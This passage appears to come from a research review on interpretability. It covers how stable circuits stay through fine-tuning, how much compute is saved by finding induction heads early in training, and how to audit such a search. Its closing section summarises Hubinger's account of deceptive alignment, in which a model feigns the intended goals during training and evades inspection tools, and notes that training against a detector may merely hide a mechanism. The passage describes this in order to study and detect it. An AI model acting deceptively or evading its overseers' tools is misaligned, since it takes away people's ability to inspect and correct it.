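| Countdown | 24% / 25% | 16 | 62 | 16.5 to 4.8 |

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Kong and colleagues group it with filling in a phrase because both depend on constraints across the whole text, while the other two tasks depend mainly on what came before. They conclude that conversion preserves more of the old computation when the task suits left-to-right processing.

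The shift to earlier layers supports this better than the overlaps do. In both pairs of models, the shift was much larger for the two tasks with global constraints, and this held for selections of 50 to 1,000 connections. In the overlaps, however, the Qwen pair kept more connections for filling in a phrase than for the name task, and the LLaMA pair kept only about a tenth of its connections on greater-than, although the original model was 94% accurate on that task.

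A modest overlap can still include the connections that matter most. When Kong and colleagues ablated the connections that the Qwen pair shared, accuracy on the name task fell to 28.1%. Ablating the same number of random connections from outside the shared set left accuracy at 92.4%. Someone could therefore have used the old circuit to find an important part of the new one, even though two-thirds of the old circuit's connections had dropped out of the top 1,000.

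These results cover only examples that both models could solve, about 20% of the total for Countdown. Dream solved 47.7% of all Countdown problems and Qwen solved 23.6%, so the comparison leaves out most of the problems Dream solved. The conversion also changed the objective, the training data and the way the models produce answers at once, so Kong and colleagues do not attribute the differences to any one of these.

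### Why the studies disagree

The model's initial ability explains part of the disagreement. When the model could already do the task, fine-tuning had an existing mechanism to strengthen, as in the work that Wang and colleagues dispute. In their own experiments, the models had to learn most of the ability, and the circuits changed substantially. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency within one study, where mastered tasks had smaller attention distances. Initial ability does not explain all of the disagreement, though, because LLaMA's greater-than circuit changed so much during conversion. Kong and colleagues' comparison also cannot fully separate ability from task type, because the two tasks with global constraints were also the ones the original models did worse on.

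The requirements of the new training seem to matter more than the number of examples. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the name task, increasing the examples from 500 to 100,000 only changed the attention distance from 1.57 to 1.50. On induction, requiring the model to preserve ten other tasks instead of none raised it from 1.43 to 1.85. A short stage with new requirements could therefore alter a circuit more than a long stage that resembles the original training. The effect of the data is less certain because no comparable experiment varies how different the new text is while keeping the task and the amount of training fixed.

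How stable a circuit looks also depends on whether one compares components or connections. In seven of Kong and colleagues' eight comparisons, the top 100 components overlapped more than the top 1,000 connections. Some of this difference is due to chance, since a model has far fewer components than connections and two unrelated selections of components will therefore share more. The exception was the name task in the Qwen pair, where the models shared about 19% of their top components but 32% of their top connections. A list of heads is therefore often, but not always, more likely to remain accurate after further training than a map of their connections.

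## What early identification saves and which errors it risks

Searching for important heads early can only save the training that would otherwise have to come first. The search itself takes the same amount of computation, because running a model on a batch of text requires the same number of operations whether its weights come from the start of training or the end. A list of heads found early can also go out of date during the rest of pretraining or in a later stage. If the finished model already exists, searching it avoids errors about which heads will last and requires no extra computation.

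### How much training an early search saves

As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token: 2 to run the model and 4 to work out how to change the weights. Screening only requires running the model, so it takes 2. The table applies this to OLMo 1B, rounded to 10⁹ parameters.

| Work | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full training run | 3,048 billion | 1.8 × 10²² |
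| Training up to 10 billion tokens | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| One pattern screen, 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens | 512,000 | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| The screen and 20 ablation tests | 10.8 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Stopping at 10 billion tokens reduces training compute about 300-fold. The search adds little, because one screen uses about a twelfth as much compute as a single training step. A developer could run it every 100 steps and add less than 0.1% to the compute used for training.

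Because most of the final induction heads appear early, Xu concludes that someone who only wants to identify the circuit could stop training after about 1% of the usual budget, which would be a real saving. Xu also concludes that researchers with limited budgets could work on intermediate checkpoints that are already public, but this saves nothing because the final checkpoints of the same three models are public too.

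A 300-fold saving is also unusual, because induction forms very early. The saving is smaller for most of the other behaviours that researchers have traced to a particular point in training.

| Behaviour | Model | Learned by (billion tokens) | Full run (billion tokens) | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Pythia 1B | 4 | 300 | 72-fold |
| Recalling capitals | OLMo-7B | 105 | 2,731 | 26-fold |
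| Recalling people's names | OLMo-7B | 294 | 2,731 | 9-fold |
| Addition | OLMo-2-1B | after annealing | about 4,000 | none |

These savings are upper limits, since the final heads may become dominant only after the model has learned the behaviour. In Pythia 1B, the head that dominates agreement at the end of training became dominant some time after 17 billion tokens. Waiting for it would reduce the saving to at most 18-fold.

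### Where the saving is useful

Early identification is most clearly useful for comparing many training runs. Xu could study only one run of each billion-parameter model because training more copies is expensive. But the compute for one full OLMo 1B run would be enough for about 300 runs of 10 billion tokens. Ten such runs would use only 3% as much compute as the full run and could show how much the timing of induction heads varies between seeds.

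Short runs could also separate the effects of architecture and data, since Pythia 1B and OLMoE differ in both. Training each architecture on the same 20 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. This would be enough to compare their early induction heads, but comparing how attention sinks spread could take about 20 times as long, since sinks made up half of OLMoE's heads only by 419 billion tokens. The short runs should follow the start of the long run's learning-rate schedule, because compressing the whole schedule into 10 billion tokens could change what the model learns.

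Another use is monitoring a run in progress. Developers already watch the training loss for trouble. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a system that checks recent losses at every step, sends a notification after a moderate spike, and automatically restarts from the last stable checkpoint after a sustained one. A circuit test could add information that the loss and task accuracy don't provide. In one Pythia-410m run, for example, a spike replaced all the neurons in the agreement circuit without reducing accuracy on agreement.

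*OUI as a Structural Observable* (2026) argues more generally that an internal signal could identify poor runs before they become expensive failures. The evidence from other kinds of network is mixed. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tested a small image network that learns without labels. After two epochs of normal training, one version continued with very small batches. Within 25 batches, a measure of its internal representations differed from the normal version's, while the difference in loss was still within the noise. But the early difference predicted a gain in accuracy, so treating it as a sign of failure would have been a mistake.

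*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three standard alarm methods on networks that also learn without labels, using runs where the start of any decline in quality was known. Even the best combinations of signal and method, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. These signals summarise whole networks, so a test aimed at a known circuit might do better, but that remains to be shown.

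An early search can also help a researcher choose components to study closely, which matters for slow methods such as path patching. The pattern screen is fast enough to run on every head at every checkpoint, since scoring the 128 heads of Pythia 1B on six attention patterns produces only 768 numbers per checkpoint. Running it throughout training would show when a head outside the chosen group becomes important.

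### Faster searches on finished models

Speeding up a slow circuit search requires a faster method, not an earlier checkpoint. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) proposes a faster way to find which block of neighbouring layers to run twice, a change that helps some models answer reasoning questions better. Finding the best block by trial means testing about 110 candidates in a 40-layer model, and according to Panuganti such searches take 7 to 25 GPU-hours per model. CircuitProbe instead runs the model once on 10 to 50 short texts, measures how each layer changes the model's internal state, and ranks the blocks. This takes less than five minutes on a CPU.

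Panuganti calls this a speedup of three to four orders of magnitude, but going from 25 hours to five minutes is a factor of 300, and going from seven hours is a factor of 84. A minute of CPU time does also cost less than a minute of GPU time. Some testing is still needed after the ranking. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the best block ranked sixth out of 114 on one of the method's two scores. Panuganti counts predictions within two layers of the best block as successes, but also reports that moving a block by a single layer removes the benefit or makes the model worse.

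The "reasoning circuits" in CircuitProbe are whole blocks of layers, with all their heads and MLPs. Panuganti selects them because running them twice helps, which does not show that the model needs them or which heads inside them matter. On a set of 250 questions, running the chosen block twice raised accuracy in four models with up to 3 billion parameters but lowered it in two models with about 7 billion, from 50.4% to 48.8% and from 52.8% to 47.2%. CircuitProbe shows that measurements that take little compute can narrow a search, but it does not find circuits like those behind induction or the name task.

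### What the errors cost

An early search can go wrong in several ways, and how much each error matters depends on whether someone wants to explain, edit, prune or monitor the model.

Heads that later leave the circuit cause the most trouble for editing. Someone could change one of the Pythia 1B heads that became attention sinks and see no effect on induction in the finished model. Someone monitoring such a head would get a false alarm when the head lost its pattern, because other heads would still do the task. An explanation would name the wrong heads but might describe the steps correctly. These heads matter little for pruning, because keeping one unnecessary head out of 128 wastes little computation.

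Heads that join late are a more serious problem for monitoring. L7.H0 was missing from Pythia 1B's early induction circuit but became part of the final one, so anyone watching only the early heads would have overlooked it. Disabling the early heads to remove an ability can fail for the same reason, if other heads take over during further training. Pruning might remove a head before it takes on a role, but networks often adapt to missing heads during training, so the loss could be small.

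A third error is to miss supporting heads that the screen cannot detect at any checkpoint. In OLMoE, the induction screen misses the duplicate-token head L3.H15 at every checkpoint. If someone pruned the head for that reason, the finished model would lose about two-thirds of its correct answers on the induction test. An explanation based on the screen would also omit the head's contribution.

An incomplete list can also make an ability look harder to remove than it is. In Pythia 410M, Xu first removed the six heads with the highest summed effective rank, which lowered induction accuracy by 43%. Removing three heads chosen by their attention patterns lowered it by 77%. Accuracy fell to zero only when Xu removed all eleven heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50. Eight of those eleven were not among the 30 heads ranked highest by effective rank.

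If the model has not yet learned the behaviour, there is no circuit to find. An attribution search may still return a list of components, but any explanation or edit based on that list would be unsound. Someone monitoring training could also wrongly take an empty result as reassurance about the finished model. OLMo-2-1B could hardly add before annealing, so repeated searches during main pretraining would have given little warning that it would learn to. Someone pruning at that stage could also remove components that addition would later need, and tests of the model's current abilities would not reveal the loss.

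### A procedure for searching early

Before searching for a circuit, the researcher should confirm that the checkpoint has the behaviour. The test should include examples on which a crude rule would fail, such as name sentences with the two names in both orders. If accuracy is no better than chance, the researcher should wait for a later checkpoint.

The next step is to screen every head at several checkpoints, for example each time the number of training tokens doubles. For tasks with several stages, Xu recommends listing the attention patterns the task might require, perhaps three to five, and screening for each. Adding a duplicate-token screen would have picked out L3.H15 in OLMoE. Measuring attention from several positions in the text also helps. When Xu did this for nine previous-token heads in the 124-million-parameter model, only seven kept the same label at all five positions.

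The researcher should then keep two lists. A strict list, with a selectivity threshold of 50, supports claims about the circuit. A wide list supplies candidates for further tests, and Xu suggests a threshold of 2 for it, roughly the top of the noise range. Xu points out that this threshold keeps every head with a selectivity of at least 10, but any threshold of 10 or lower would do the same. A better test is whether the wide list would have included heads that joined the final circuit late. It would have included OLMoE's L9.H8, which had a selectivity of 25 when the circuit formed, but missed OLMo's L12.H8, which had a selectivity of 1.

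The wide list is also long. In the finished Pythia 1B, 33 of the 128 heads exceed the noise level. If only the three heads in the strict circuit belong to the final circuit, the wide list's precision is 9%.

Ablation can show which candidates matter. The researcher removes the strict list, then adds groups from the wide list, and compares each result with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. Xu's minimum of five random sets for doubtful cases is too small to rule out luck. If the selected heads were no more important than others, removing them would still have about a one-in-six chance of doing more damage than removing any of the five random sets. With n random sets, the chance is about 1/(n + 1), so 19 sets reduce it to 5%. For a billion-parameter model, 19 control runs together take less compute than two training steps.

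The same ablations should cover other tasks, to check that the heads are not simply important to everything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a measure for this:

specificity = |effect on the target task| / Σ |effect on each task|

The sum includes the target task and the control tasks. If removing the heads lowers accuracy by 30 points on induction and by 5 points on each of two control tasks, specificity is 30/40, or 0.75. Heads that mattered equally to every task would score 1/3 with two control tasks and 1/10 with nine, so a score is hard to interpret without the number of tasks.

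Finally, the researcher should repeat the search on the model that people will use, after any annealing and fine-tuning, and screen every head again, including those on neither early list. Repeating the search takes little compute, but it requires the finished model, so the early search saves no training in this case. It does give the researcher a head start and a record of how the circuit changed. The early search saves training only when nobody needs to finish the run, as in a comparison of many short runs, and the conclusions then apply only to circuits at that stage.

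### Watching a mechanism form

Checkpoints may also be worth studying for safety, even when doing so saves no computation. Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, argues that developers need to see how training changes a model's internal structure, because otherwise they have to get that structure right on the first try. His main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves during training as though it has the intended goals when it does not. Such a model might also evade researchers' inspection tools. Hubinger suggests that developers who understood training well enough might see the planning for this evasion as it developed.

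A related strategy is precursor checking: looking for something a model must have before it can become deceptive. Hubinger's example is the ability to plan far ahead. Developers could test for this before the model becomes deceptive and can hide it. The strategy fails if a model can become deceptive without the precursor, and Hubinger warns that limiting how far ahead a model plans may not prevent deception. A model that plans only a short way ahead might cooperate with later versions of itself, and so behave much like one that plans further ahead.

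The OLMoE head L6.H1 is a modest example of how a model's training history can reveal something that a screen of the finished model misses. Xu tested the head in the finished model because it had been a strong induction head early in training, and found that it still mattered. But removing each head of the finished model in turn would also have revealed this, and the case did not involve concealment.

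Detecting deception would be much harder than tracking induction heads, because researchers know what attention pattern an induction head has but have no comparable test for deception. Hubinger distinguishes best-case transparency, where researchers can explain particular parts of a model, from worst-case transparency, where they can establish whether a property exists anywhere in it. Tracking induction heads is an example of best-case transparency, but ruling out deception requires worst-case transparency, which Hubinger expects to be extremely difficult to achieve if the model is trying to evade researchers' tools.

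Developers can also miss the formation of a mechanism if it happens between two checkpoints or if they don't recognise its early form. Even if they detect the mechanism, they may not be able to remove it. Training the model until their test no longer detects the mechanism may only hide it from that test.

Early identification requires access to intermediate checkpoints. Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE are unusual in making theirs public. Developers of closed models seldom share them with outsiders, so independent researchers depend on those developers for access or test results. Because a pattern screen takes so little compute, a developer could run agreed tests throughout training and publish the results without releasing any weights. Outsiders would then have to trust that the developer had run the tests properly and reported all the results.
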